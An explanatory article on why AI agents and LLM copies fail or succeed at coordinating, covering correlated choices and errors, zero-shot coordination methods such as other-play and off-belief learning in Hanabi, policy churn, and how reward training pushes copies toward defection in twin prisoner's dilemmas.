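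Telling agents to avoid arbitrary conventions can make it harder for them to assign roles. In another of the games, two players have to cross a fragile bridge, which collapses if both are on it for more than one turn in a row, with a penalty of 1,000 points. Without special instructions, copies of Grok 4.1 Fast failed in 14% of games. Hayler and colleagues then told them to avoid signals and role assignments that could just as well be reversed. The average score rose from −150 to −16, so the copies evidently caused far fewer collapses. But failures rose to 30%, because the choice of who goes first is arbitrary, and the copies sometimes stood at the edge, each waiting for the other.

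### Too many agents with the same idea

The same problem appears when many agents compete for something with limited capacity. The standard example is the El Farol bar problem, which the economist W. Brian Arthur published in 1994. Each week, people who can't consult one another decide whether to go to a bar that is pleasant only if it isn't too full. If they all reason alike and expect a quiet evening, they all go and the bar is packed.

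Correlation between the agents' choices determines how far attendance swings. Suppose *N* agents each go with probability *p*, and every pair of choices has a correlation of ρ. Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, derive the variance of the total by adding up the variances of the single choices and the covariances of all the pairs:

variance = *Np*(1 − *p*) + *N*(*N* − 1)ρ*p*(1 − *p*) = *Np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*N* − 1)ρ]

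If 100 agents each go half the time, average attendance is 50. If they choose independently, the variance is 25 and the standard deviation is 5. If ρ is 0.1, the variance is 25 × 10.9, or 272.5, and the standard deviation is about 16.5.

A modest shared influence can produce a correlation of 0.1. Suppose all the agents read the same forecast, and half the time it makes each agent 66% likely to go, while the other half it makes each 34% likely to go. Each agent still goes on half of all evenings, so watching a single agent wouldn't reveal any difference from an independent one, but the correlation between any two agents is about 0.1. If the bar holds 60, independent agents overfill it on about 2% of evenings, while agents that follow the forecast overfill it on about 44%.

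Assigning roles works better than having agents choose independently. If odd-numbered agents go one week and even-numbered agents the next, exactly 50 attend every time. The average correlation between two agents' choices is then −1/99, the value at which the variance in the formula is zero.

Mori and Johnson tested LLMs on this kind of problem in February 2026. In each round, three or four agents decided whether to request one unit of a resource with a capacity of one or two units. An agent gained a point for requesting when there was room or for staying away when there wasn't, and otherwise lost a point. The agents knew the number of players, the capacity and the number of requests in recent rounds, but they couldn't communicate. Each of the 43 runs lasted 30 to 100 rounds.

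If four agents share a resource with room for two, and each tosses a coin to decide whether to request it, three or four of them will request it and overload it 31.25% of the time. The smaller models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku) overloaded it in 53.8% of rounds, and the larger ones (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5) in 72.5%.

Mori and Johnson suggest that the larger models did worse because they reason alike and so act together, but their data don't establish this. The runs also differed in the personalities the prompts gave the agents and in how much randomness the experimenters added, so model size may not explain the gap, as they acknowledge. A high overload rate also doesn't require correlation, since four independent agents that each requested the resource 74% of the time would overload it about as often as the larger models did.

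Runs in which all the agents had the same personality also point to excessive demand. When a resource had room for one agent, three agents described as optimists overloaded it in 89% of rounds, while three described as cautious did so in 25%. Correlations between agents' choices were low in these runs, so the optimists seem to have asked too often rather than at the same moments.

A follow-up, *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026), found that the value of diversity and learning depends on how scarce the resource is. Seven very small models, with 124 to 410 million parameters, predicted the next round's demand, and a separate program turned each prediction into a probability of requesting access. When there was room for fewer than about half the agents, agents that requested access at random, with the right calculated probability, overloaded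 the resource least. When there was more room, diverse models that adapted to their results did best.

Johnson attributes this to the size of the groups that act together. In the runs where agents could also form groups, the seven usually split into two opposed groups of three and one lone agent. A group of three overloads a resource with room for two whenever it acts, but fits into one with room for four. The outside program handled much of the task, and these models are tiny by current standards, so the effect of group size is more likely to generalise than the exact threshold.

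### Giving copies different inputs

A test of current models gives better evidence about correlation. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, gave each agent one job to complete on either of two servers. In one warm-up version, server A could take six jobs per round and server B two, and all the agents saw how many requests each server had received. In each of the twelve groups, all sixteen copies of GPT-6 Luna chose A, the ten that A turned away all switched to B, and the eight that B turned away all went back to A. Without the shared counts, most of the agents that A turned away tried A again, and the groups finished their jobs sooner.

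In the main comparison, nine agents had one round left, and a shared record showed that server A was working again after a failure. The best division would complete eight jobs, six at A and two at server B. If each agent independently chose A with a probability of 0.74, they would complete 7.4 on average. Copies of Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol sent nearly every job to A and completed about six. Copies of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite spread out but favoured B, the smaller server, and completed 4.9 on average.

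Ezaki and colleagues then added a number between 0 and 1 to each agent's prompt, without saying what it was for. In some groups all nine agents received the same number, and in others each received a different one. Across all the groups, the two arrangements used the same set of prompts.

| Model | Jobs completed with no number | Same number for all nine | Different numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.0 | 5.1 | 7.3 |
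| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.0 | 5.5 | 7.3 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.2 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |

Sol sent almost the same share of jobs to A in both arrangements, 160 of 216 with shared numbers and 158 with different ones. Only the grouping changed, so the gain of two jobs came from breaking the correlation within each group. Sol tended to choose B when the number was above about 0.7, so a whole group with a shared number sometimes chose B together and overloaded it.

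Haiku ignored the numbers, so giving copies different inputs doesn't help unless their policy responds to the difference. But with an explicit rule that agents with numbers below 0.22 go to B and all others go to A, both Haiku and Sol followed the rule exactly and completed about 7.5 jobs. They fell short of eight because the number of agents with numbers below 0.22 varied by chance. A numbered list that assigned two particular agents to B would have removed that variation.

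Crowding causes a loss only when demand exceeds capacity. If six jobs were left instead of nine, all of them could go to A without a problem.

### Copies that are wrong together

Systems that behave identically also make the same mistakes. Suppose each of twenty delivery robots misreads a sign on one day in ten. If their errors are independent, about two robots fail on a typical day. If the robots are copies that all misread the same sign, all twenty fail on one day in ten and none fail on the others. Both cases average two failures a day, but an operator who needs at least a few robots working every day can cope only if the errors are independent.

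Agreement between copies is also weak evidence that they are right. If three independent checkers are each wrong 10% of the time, a majority of them is wrong only 2.8% of the time, but three checkers that always make the same errors are wrong 10% of the time, as often as one. Running an LLM at a higher temperature makes its copies vary in their occasional errors, but if the model has learned something false, most copies will still repeat it.

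Using different models helps less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 LLMs. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models picking wrong answers at random on a four-option question would agree a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different developers. The overlap that helps LLMs name the same city without communicating therefore makes them less useful as checks on one another.

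### Same, complementary or independent?

A short calculation shows which kind of behaviour a task needs. Take two systems with two possible actions each and a shared payoff. Describe the actions in absolute terms, such as "south side" instead of "right", and compute

*D* = payoff if both take the first action + payoff if both take the second − the two payoffs when they take different actions

Let *X* be 1 if A takes the first action and 0 otherwise, and define *Y* likewise for B. We can write any four payoffs as *c* + α*X* + β*Y* + *DXY*. The average of *XY* is the product of the frequencies with which A and B take the first action, plus the covariance of *X* and *Y*. So if those frequencies stay fixed, the average payoff rises with the covariance when *D* is positive and falls with it when *D* is negative.

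| Task | Both take the first action | Both take the second | They differ | *D* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meet at one of two doors | 1 | 1 | 0 or 0 | 2 |
| Divide two parcels | 0 | 0 | 1 or 1 | −2 |
| Pass in a corridor (south or north side) | 0 | 0 | 1 or 1 | −2 |
| Find an error in a document (find or miss) | 1 | 0 | 1 or 1 | −1 |
| Deliver separate parcels (on time or late) | 2 | 0 | 1 or 1 | 0 |

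If *D* is positive, the systems should act the same way, and the earlier sections about matching apply. If *D* is zero, the average payoff doesn't depend on whether they act alike, although an operator may still care whether many failures happen on the same day.

If *D* is negative, the systems need complementary actions. If they differ in some way that both know about, such as the direction they face, their aircraft address or their assigned role, a single shared rule can give each system its own part. Without such a difference, identical systems can do no better in one attempt than choose independently at random. This divides two parcels correctly half the time, while identical deterministic copies never do. Error checking usually lacks such a difference too, because nobody can assign each checker its mistakes in advance, so the practical aim is to use checkers whose mistakes have as little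 in common as possible.

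## Why training on reward produces incompatible conventions

Most AI systems learn conventions such as "meet at the north door" in training rather than from rules designers write by hand. When several conventions earn the same reward, chance determines which one the systems learn, as it did for the two robots that settled on the door where they first happened to meet.

### How chance picks a convention

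Hu and colleagues illustrate this with a game of ten levers. Two players who can't communicate each pull one lever, and they get a reward only if they pull the same one. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth.

In self-play, the same policy controls both players. If it pulls lever *i* with probability *p*ᵢ, and a match on that lever pays *r*ᵢ, then pulling lever *i* earns *r*ᵢ*p*ᵢ on average. Suppose the starting weights happen to give lever 4 a probability of 11% and every other lever just under 10%. Pulling lever 4 then earns 0.11 on average, compared with about 0.10 for the other levers that pay 1 and about 0.09 for the lever that pays 0.9. Training makes lever 4 more likely, which raises its average reward, which makes it more likely still, until the policy pulls nothing else. The policy could settle on the 0.9 lever only if that lever started out about 1.11 times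 as likely as any other.

Another training run starts with different weights and may settle on a different lever. Each policy earns 1 with the partner it trained with, but players from two separate runs match only one time in nine, so they average 0.11. They would have earned 0.9 if both had pulled the odd lever, the only one of its kind. When Hu and colleagues ran the experiment with 30 random seeds, the self-play agents earned 1 in training but failed to coordinate with agents from other runs.

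With a stranger, the odd lever would be the better choice even if its reward were only 0.2, because guessing among the other nine earns 1/9 on average. Self-play moves away from the odd lever because two players that train together never have to coordinate with a stranger. A developer who compared training scores would also prefer the wrong agents, since pairs that settle on one of the other nine levers score 1 and pairs that choose the odd lever score 0.9.

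### Private codes in Hanabi

Hanabi, a cooperative card game, allows many more private conventions. Players see their partner's cards but not their own, and together they try to build five stacks, one for each colour, in order from 1 to 5. The maximum score is 25. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or uses one of a limited number of hints to point out all the partner's cards of one colour or number. Three wrong plays end the game.

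Because hints are scarce, a pair of agents does better if a hint conveys more than its literal meaning. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* gives the example of a pair that uses "blue" to mean "play your first card from the left". Hu and colleagues describe two agents whose conventions clashed. One hinted a certain colour to make its partner discard the first card, but the other took that hint as an instruction to play the second card.

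Twelve agents trained with what was then a leading self-play method, using four network designs and three seeds for each, averaged 23.97 points with partners from their own training run and 2.52 with one another. All players share the score, so no conflict of interest contributed to the failure. If a code gives each of the five colours its own meaning, there are 120 equally good ways to assign the meanings, and two runs that chose at random would agree on the whole code only once in 120 times.

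A temporary reward early in training can determine which convention agents adopt. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021) report in *Off-Belief Learning* that one training method consistently produced agents that used number hints to tell a partner to play a card. They got agents to use colour hints instead by adding an extra reward for hinting colours early in training. The agents kept using colour hints after that stage, presumably because each agent's partner had by then learned to respond to them.

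These agents start from random weights, whereas an LLM begins its feedback training with habits learned from text. Those habits make its conventions depend less on chance, as does a penalty for moving away from a shared starting policy. But the text doesn't determine every convention. In the Cat and Dog game, some LLMs wrote programs with opposite codes in response to separate copies of the same request.

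### Other-play

Other-play, the remedy that Hu and colleagues propose, scrambles the labels during training so that agents can't rely on them:

1. The designer lists the relabellings that leave the game unchanged. In the lever game, these are the ways of renumbering the nine full-value levers. In Hanabi, they are the 120 ways of swapping the colours.
2. At the start of each practice game, the training program draws a random relabelling for each player. A card that one player sees as blue may look green to the other.
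3. The two play the game, and training adjusts the policy in the usual way.

Let *J*(π¹, π²) be the average reward when the first player follows policy π¹ and the second follows π². Self-play looks for the pair of policies that makes *J*(π¹, π²) as large as possible. Other-play instead maximises

E *J*(π¹, φ(π²))

where φ is a relabelling drawn at random from the list, φ(π²) is the second player's policy after the relabelling, and E stands for the average over all the draws.

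In the lever game, a policy that always pulls lever 4 now faces a partner that pulls each of the nine full-value levers equally often, so it earns 1/9. A policy that pulls the odd lever earns 0.9, because relabelling never moves that lever. The reward in training matches the reward with unfamiliar partners, and the agents in the experiment earned 0.9 in both settings.

Hu and colleagues also gave their Hanabi agent an extra task, predicting whether each of its cards was safe to play or discard.

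| Training method | Score with own partner | Score with separately trained agents |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with the prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Other-play with the prediction task | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The prediction task helped even without other-play, probably because it encouraged agents to act on information about their cards rather than on a code. Neither change noticeably lowered the agents' scores with their own partners. So private codes weren't necessary for a high score here, but nothing in self-play discouraged them.

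Twenty members of a board game club then played one game with each of two agents. They averaged 15.75 points with the best other-play agent and 9.15 with a strong self-play agent. The self-play agent had scored 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their seeds, so a good score between near-identical runs doesn't guarantee that people can follow the agents' convention.

If one designer uses other-play, the other can do no better than to use it too, provided that the options have no labels that both sides recognise. This guarantee requires both designers to know the game's symmetries, and it gives little assurance about a partner that learned in some other way.

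Agents trained with other-play still develop some private codes. One agent in the experiment used "any colour hint means play your fifth card", which works however the colours are swapped. Agents with larger and more complicated networks developed more varied strategies and did worse together.

In a simpler case from *Expected Return Symmetries*, two players choose between two equally good levers, see each other's choice, and choose again. If they matched the first time, they will match again if both repeat their choice or both switch. Renumbering the levers doesn't turn one rule into the other, so some runs of other-play learn to repeat and others learn to switch. People would almost certainly repeat, but both rules earn the same reward.

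A third lever removes this problem. After a match, only repeating is safe, because players who switch have two levers to choose from and may pick different ones. After a mismatch, both players can choose the lever that neither of them pulled. If each match is worth 1 point, other-play agents average 1⅓ points out of 2, since only the first choice depends on luck.

When all the options are interchangeable and there is only one round, other-play gives agents nothing to coordinate on. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) proposes that agents read each other's attention and use it to choose the same option. This adds a channel between the agents, which systems from different firms may not have.

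Most tests of other-play use one team's code with different seeds, but real designers would each write their own code. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, imitated this by building 22 versions of an other-play program that differed in network type, learning schedule and other details. They trained each version eight times and kept the eleven versions that did well enough with their own partners. In the Yokai Learning Environment, a recent alternative to Hanabi, agents from the same version averaged 4.89 together, and agents from different versions averaged 4.85. This is encouraging for designers who have agreed to use other-play, although one team wrote all the versions and tested them in a single game.

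### Off-belief learning

A code works only if the receiver reads something into the sender's action. Off-belief learning, the method that Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021, prevents this by fixing in advance how an agent interprets what its partner has done:

1. The designers choose a starting policy π₀, usually one that acts completely at random.
2. When the agent estimates what it can't see, it assumes that all past actions came from π₀.
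3. It then chooses the best action on the assumption that everyone will follow the new policy, π₁, from now on.

A random player would hint "green" just as often whatever else was true of the card, so the agent learns from the hint only that the card is green. The agent can still plan ahead, because it expects its partner to make good use of such facts.

The method has only one possible result for a given π₀. In symbols, the new policy takes action *a* after a history τ with a probability proportional to

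exp(*Q*(*a*, τ)/*T*)

where *Q* is the average future reward under the assumptions in steps 2 and 3, and *T* is a small number that sets how much the policy varies its choices. At the last turn of the game, *Q* depends only on the agent's beliefs, which π₀ has already fixed, so there is only one answer. Once the last turn is settled, there is only one answer for the turn before it, and so on back to the start. Starting weights and lucky successes therefore make no difference, at least in theory.

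The Cat and Dog game comes from this study. If Bob assumes that Alice acted at random, he learns nothing about the animal from a light, so he declines to guess. Alice expects this and removes the wall. In ten separate runs, every pairing of off-belief agents scored a safe 5. The self-play agents all used the light, and pairs from different runs scored 10 about half the time and −10 the rest of the time.

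The level 1 agent loses points in Hanabi because it infers nothing from its partner's actions, so Hu and colleagues repeated the process. The level 2 agent interprets past actions as if they came from the level 1 policy, which shares useful facts and avoids wasteful moves. The level 3 agent does the same with the level 2 policy. These agents regain some of the benefit of inferring meaning from actions, and separate runs still learn the same interpretations because they began with the same policy.

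The next table shows how well the agents played with several kinds of partner. The number-hint partner is one of the other-play agents, the colour-hint partner was trained with the early extra reward, and the imitator learned from records of human games.

| Agent | Own partner | Same method, separate run | Number-hint partner | Colour-hint partner | Imitator of people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other-play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 22.81 | 4.05 | 8.55 |
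| Off-belief, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 10.83 | 13.21 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 14.46 | 21.78 | 16.76 |

With off-belief learning, level 1 agents scored nearly 21 without any conventions, and level 4 agents lost almost nothing when they played with agents from a separate training run. But the level 4 agents' score dropped from 23.76 to 14.46 when they played with the number-hint partner, which had learned by another method. For their agents to coordinate well, both designers have to use off-belief learning and agree on π₀ and the number of levels.

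Off-belief learning can't help the two robots choose the same door. If both players act at the same moment, neither has a past action to interpret, and the method becomes ordinary self-play. Designers can avoid that by treating one player as if it moved first in secret. But the second player then assumes that the first chose at random, so it has no reason to prefer either door. The method now has a unique result, but in it both players choose at random and meet only half the time.

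In practice, training also doesn't always produce a unique policy. In the Cat and Dog game, agents at higher levels began to differ between runs because some situations came up too rarely in training for the agents to learn them well, and the errors grew with each further level.

### Expected return symmetries

Other-play needs a list of relabellings, which may be unknown for a complicated task. *Expected Return Symmetries* describes how agents can find suitable ones by trial and error. An expected return symmetry is a relabelling of observations and actions that turns any policy with the best possible self-play score into another policy with that score. It can change the rules of the game. Suppose a match on one lever gives a reward of 1 immediately, and a match on another gives the same reward a step later. Swapping the levers changes the rules, because the rewards come at different times,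 but not the total reward. Two training runs could settle on different levers, and ordinary other-play would not prepare agents from one run to play with agents from the other.

The definition covers only policies that choose better actions more often but sometimes try worse ones. Without this restriction, a relabelling could count as a symmetry even if it made no sense in situations that the best players never reach.

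In Hanabi, each designer's procedure has three steps:

1. Train six self-play policies from different seeds.
2. Search for relabellings that keep these policies' scores high, and keep the best eleven.
3. Train new agents with other-play, using those eleven relabellings.

Agents from five designers, simulated by separate runs, averaged 21.64 points with one another. Agents that used other-play with all 120 colour swaps averaged 8.61, and plain self-play agents averaged 4.02. All three groups scored about 24 with their own partners. The other-play score of 8.61 is far below the 15 to 22 points in the original other-play experiments, so the method's success seems to depend heavily on the underlying learning algorithm.

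The benefit was much smaller in Overcooked V2, a game in which two cooks prepare food together. When agents from separate training runs played together, the new method raised their average score from 6.74 to only 15.8. When agents played with their own training partners, it lowered their score from 162 to 28. In that game, a designer might reasonably prefer that the two systems agree on a convention in advance.

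Like other-play, the method fails in the two-lever game with two rounds. It also depends on the policies that each designer trains in the first step. If those policies miss a whole family of conventions, the search may find nothing that prepares the agent for those conventions.

### When people score the same behaviour differently

So far the reward has been exact, and the problem has come from different conventions earning the same reward. When people give the reward, they can also score nearly identical behaviour differently.

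Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, examined data from 50 people who watched agents learn three visual tasks: bowling, finding treasure, and hide and seek. The evaluators scored the agent continuously from −1 to 1 for five or ten minutes per task. When Ji and Chen grouped short clips by visual similarity, clips close to each other often had very different scores. Pairs of nearly identical clips from different points in a session also had clearly different scores. The pattern was weaker in bowling, which is shorter and more static.

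Ji and Chen suggest that people change their standards as the agent learns. An evaluator may reward wandering around the map at first and penalise it later, once the agent should be heading for the treasure. Tiredness and lapses of attention may also contribute. The evidence consists of plots and selected examples rather than a single measure of inconsistency. Each clip contains only three images, while the evaluator had seen everything earlier, so some of the differences in scores may have been justified. For example, an agent that has just circled the same room three times deserves a lower score than one that has just entered it.

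Such variation matters for coordination because it can break a tie differently for different systems. Suppose the north and south doors are equally good, and two robots learn from separate sets of ratings. If one evaluator is in a generous mood when the first robot goes north, and another is when the second goes south, the first robot learns to prefer north and the second south, even though neither door is better. Random errors like these would give the robots different preferences half the time. If both robots learned from the same ratings in the same way, the errors would give them the same preference and would not harm their coordination.

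Inconsistent scores can also create extra switch points within a single policy. If a robot gets a high score for going north at a congestion score of 30 and a low one at 31, a flexible enough network may learn to change doors between those two congestion scores.

*Pref-GUIDE* reduces the inconsistency in two ways. First, it compares behaviour only within windows of about five seconds, because the evaluator's standard probably doesn't change in that time, and treats two clips as equal if their scores differ by less than 5% of the range. Second, it trains a reward model for each evaluator and has the models vote on which of two clips is better. With all 50 evaluators, agents trained on the votes did better than those trained on raw scores in all three tasks. Ji and Chen measured only how well single agents did their tasks, so the effect on coordination is still a guess. Voting should remove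 some accidental differences between evaluators, but if two conventions are equally good, treating them as equal leaves the choice between them to chance again.

### Actions that flip during training

The learning process itself can also make a policy inconsistent, even if the reward is exact. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) studied agents that learn a value for each action and prefer the action with the highest value. They compared each agent's preferred actions before and after a single update, in situations from 15 Atari games.

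In a typical run of DQN, then a standard method, a single update changed the preferred action in about 10% of situations. More than fifty practitioners had estimated in a survey how many updates such a change would take, and their median estimate was 1,000. Over a full run of ten million updates, the preferred action in an average situation changed about a million times.

Most of these changes don't seem to improve the policy. Late in training, when scores had stopped rising, each update still changed about 5% of the preferred actions, and these changes weren't mainly swaps between actions with the same effect. They most likely happen because each update draws on a small, noisy sample of experience but adjusts weights that the network uses for all inputs. When Schaul and colleagues replaced the deep network with a simple linear one, the preferred actions changed much less.

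Suppose two robots run versions of a policy that are one update apart and choose differently in 5% of situations. If a joint task takes ten decisions and the disagreements are independent, the robots will agree on all ten in only about 60% of attempts. Both versions may still get the same score on every test that involves a single robot.

A later study, *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024), describes how churn sustains itself. Each update also changes the network's outputs for situations outside the sample. Unplanned changes in the estimated values cause unplanned changes in the actions, which then disturb the next estimates.

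Both studies concern changes to a policy's weights rather than to its observations, but a policy is sensitive to both when it values two actions almost equally. Schaul and colleagues found less churn when they used a training method that widens the gap between action values. Successful coordination may widen it too. Once two robots always meet at the north door, going north earns 1 and going south earns 0, so only a large error would reverse the preference.

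The 2022 agents were tiny by current standards, with a few million weights, and they learned differently from LLMs. The percentages are therefore weak evidence of how much an update changes an LLM agent. Churn can also be useful. In Atari, it helped agents explore, and removing it sometimes made them learn worse. It harms coordination when two systems stop at different points in training, for example because a company has updated only half its fleet.

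### Training with varied partners

Self-play rewards private conventions because the agent trains only with a partner that shares them. If an agent instead trains with many partners that use different conventions, a private convention fails often enough to lower the agent's score.

Suppose half of Alice's training partners in the Cat and Dog game take "on" to mean cat and half take it to mean dog. Using the light then earns her less reward than removing the wall, so ordinary reward training will teach her to remove the wall, without needing a list of symmetries or a rule about how to interpret a partner. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) classifies training with a population of partners separately from methods that try to avoid arbitrary conventions.

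The choice of training partners matters. In the lever game, a population of self-play agents contains players that pull each of the nine full-value levers and none that pulls the odd one. A newcomer that trains with them earns 0.11 on average from any full-value lever and nothing from the odd lever, so it never learns to pull the odd lever, which would work best between strangers. Hu and colleagues also tried population training in Hanabi, and it didn't produce high scores between agents from separate runs.

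Varied partners help more when the game lasts long enough for an agent to notice what its partner is doing. Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models*, tested this in Overcooked, an earlier version of the cooking game. Their method, GOAT, searches for the partners that the learning agent handles worst:

1. A generative model learns to imitate many different cooperative players, and its weights then stay fixed.
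2. A second program searches for settings of this model that produce difficult partners. It measures difficulty by regret, which is the partner's score with a copy of itself minus its score with the learning agent.
3. The learning agent trains with these partners. As it improves, their regret falls, and the search moves on to others.

Searching for partners with high regret avoids useless ones. A search for low scores alone would choose a partner that stands still in a corner, as happened in one version of the experiment. Such a partner does badly with everyone, including a copy of itself, so its regret is low. Fixing the generative model's weights also prevents the search from generating partners that deliberately sabotage the game.

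Forty people recruited online each played six rounds, each time with a different AI partner. In the harder of two kitchens, where players could make soup from onions or tomatoes, they scored 38% more with GOAT than with the best previous method. The difference in the easier kitchen was not significant. The size of the improvement is uncertain. One reported test puts the odds of so large a difference arising by chance below 1 in 10¹⁸⁰, which is hard to obtain from 40 people unless the test treated many measurements from each person as independent.

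The method's variety is also limited by its generative model, which needs enough examples of cooperative play to learn from. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that training with diverse partners often fails to produce reliable coordination with new ones. Its alternative blocks parts of the game during training so that the agent meets a wider range of imperfect partners. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) points out that most such methods vary the partners but keep the environment fixed. An agent may then learn to cope with unfamiliar partners only in a familiar environment, so the paper's method varies both.

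Training with varied partners rewards an agent for adapting, which is different from acting consistently. Adapting suits a human partner who keeps to their own habits. Two adaptive agents could have more trouble, because each waits to see what the other will do, like the two self-driving cars at the narrow passage. To prepare agents for this, training would have to include partners that also adapt.

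## Reward training in games against copies

Once two robots expect to meet at the north door, neither gains by going south. In other situations, each system does better by abandoning the joint plan, even when it knows that the other will follow the plan. In these situations, copies of one model can learn to act alike and still earn less reward than they could.

The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two stalls sell the same goods at a one-day fair, and an AI system sets the price at each. Each system can cooperate by keeping the usual price or defect by slashing it.

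| | B holds | B slashes |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds** | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **A slashes** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

Slashing earns A one point more than holding, whatever B does: 2 instead of 1 if B holds, and 0 instead of −1 if B slashes. The same is true for B. If both stalls slash for this reason, each earns 0, although each would have earned 1 if both had held.

### Choosing against a copy

Suppose both stalls use the same model with the same instructions. If the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, the stalls will either both hold or both slash. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter argued in 1983 that such players should be "superrational". Players who know that they all reason alike should expect to reach the same answer, so they should choose whatever is best if everyone chooses it, which at the fair is to hold.

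Philosophers disagree about whether this is sound. Causal decision theory judges an action by what it causes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, the probability of an outcome should depend on the action causally, not merely as evidence. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) points out that even identical deterministic agents don't affect each other's actions. The causal theory therefore recommends slashing. Evidential decision theory recommends the action that the agent would most like to learn it had taken. A model that holds has evidence that its copy holds too, so this theory can recommend holding.

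The evidence is weaker if the model chooses partly at random, as LLMs usually do. Suppose each copy independently holds with probability *p*. Holding then earns 2*p* − 1 on average, and slashing earns 2*p*. If the model knows *p* exactly, its own action gives it no new evidence about its copy, so slashing is the better choice even under the evidential theory.

If the model doesn't know *p*, its own action changes its estimate of *p*. Let *h* be the estimate if it holds and *s* the estimate if it slashes. Holding is better news only if 2*h* − 1 is greater than 2*s*, so *h* must exceed *s* by more than one half. A model that considers every value of *p* equally likely should slash, because its estimates would be 2/3 and 1/3. If it is instead sure that *p* is either 0 or 1, its estimates would be 1 and 0, and it should hold. The evidential case for holding is therefore strongest when a model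 is highly repeatable but can't tell in advance which action it will take.

### What receives the credit

Reward training can favour one of these answers without any theory of rational choice. Let A hold with probability *p* and B with probability *q*. A gains 2 points whenever B holds and loses 1 whenever A itself holds, so A's average reward is

2*q* − *p*

If training treats B's behaviour as fixed, any increase in *p* lowers A's reward, so training lowers *p*. But if A and B are copies, *q* equals *p* and the average reward is 2*p* − *p* = *p*, so raising *p* raises the reward. The results differ only because the second calculation includes the change in the copy's behaviour.

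A common way to train LLMs ignores the fact that changing the model also changes its copy. The training program samples a group of answers from one model, scores each, and makes the answers that beat the group's average more likely. If the model holds 90% of the time, then against a copy, holding earns 0.8 on average and slashing earns 1.8, while the overall average is 0.9. Training therefore makes both the model and its copy slash more often, which lowers the average reward. Slashing still earns one point more than holding however often the model holds, so the decline continues until nearly every answer slashes and earns almost nothing.

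If every answer in the group holds, all the scores are equal and training has nothing to reinforce. A perfectly repeatable model that always held would therefore keep holding, but a few random exceptions are enough to start the decline.

The result changes if training rewards something other than a single player's points. Every row of the table except the last is for a partner assumed to hold 90% of the time. In the last row, a policy plays against a copy of itself.

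| What training scores | Holding | Slashing |
|---|---|---|
| One action, by that player's points | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| One action, by both players' points added together | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| A whole policy, by its points against a copy | 1 | 0 |

Adding up the points also fixed the problem in the investment game. Scoring a whole policy requires a different kind of training. One method is to make a small random change to the model's weights, have the changed model play a copy with the same change, and favour changes that score well. Because the copy changes too, the score is *p*, so training raises *p*.

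Bell and colleagues proved a more general result about action-level credit in 2021. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) summarises it as showing that when rewards depend directly on the policy, agents that learn a value for each action can settle only on "ratifiable" policies, and so may miss the best one. A policy is ratifiable if an agent that expects to follow it would see no gain in doing something else. Always holding is not ratifiable, because a model that expects its copy to hold can gain by slashing.

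A judge's beliefs can also affect what training rewards. *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems* (Oesterheld, 2019) considers agents that seek an overseer's approval. Suppose a judge sees only one stall's decision and scores it by the result the judge expects. A judge who believes that copies act alike would give 1 for holding and 0 for slashing, so training on these scores would teach the model to hold. Human ratings could therefore have a different effect from points in the game.

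### The experiment with Kimi K2.6

In August 2026, *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas* reported a test of action-level credit on Kimi K2.6, an LLM from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The "RL" in the title stands for reinforcement learning, which means training on reward.

The experimenters wrote 32 prompts, each containing a prisoner's dilemma. One described the fair with two stalls. Another asked for a haiku and based the score only on whether it mentioned a river. Every prompt told the model that the other player was a copy with the same weights and the same prompt. Training then repeated three steps:

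1. The model answered each prompt 16 times.
2. A program gave each answer its average points against the other 15.
3. Training made answers above the group's average more likely and answers below it less likely.

The average reward fell during training, as the calculation predicts, and training converged after 70 rounds. In a group of 16, slashing at the fair earns about 1.13 points more than holding. The difference would be 1 point if each answer also played against itself.

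Some prompts offered 10 points instead of 2 for defecting against a cooperator. In those games, the best shared policy is for each copy to cooperate independently about 56% of the time, which would average 2.5 points, compared with 1 for always cooperating. Always defecting still earns 0, so training led away from the best policy in both versions.

The model's reasoning about the fair changed too. In a sample from the first round, it wrote that slashing was better whatever the other stall did. It then wrote that a copy would reach the same conclusion it did, and it held. In a sample from the last round, it again wrote that the other stall was a copy, but added that holding made sense only if its choice could influence the other stall, and it slashed.

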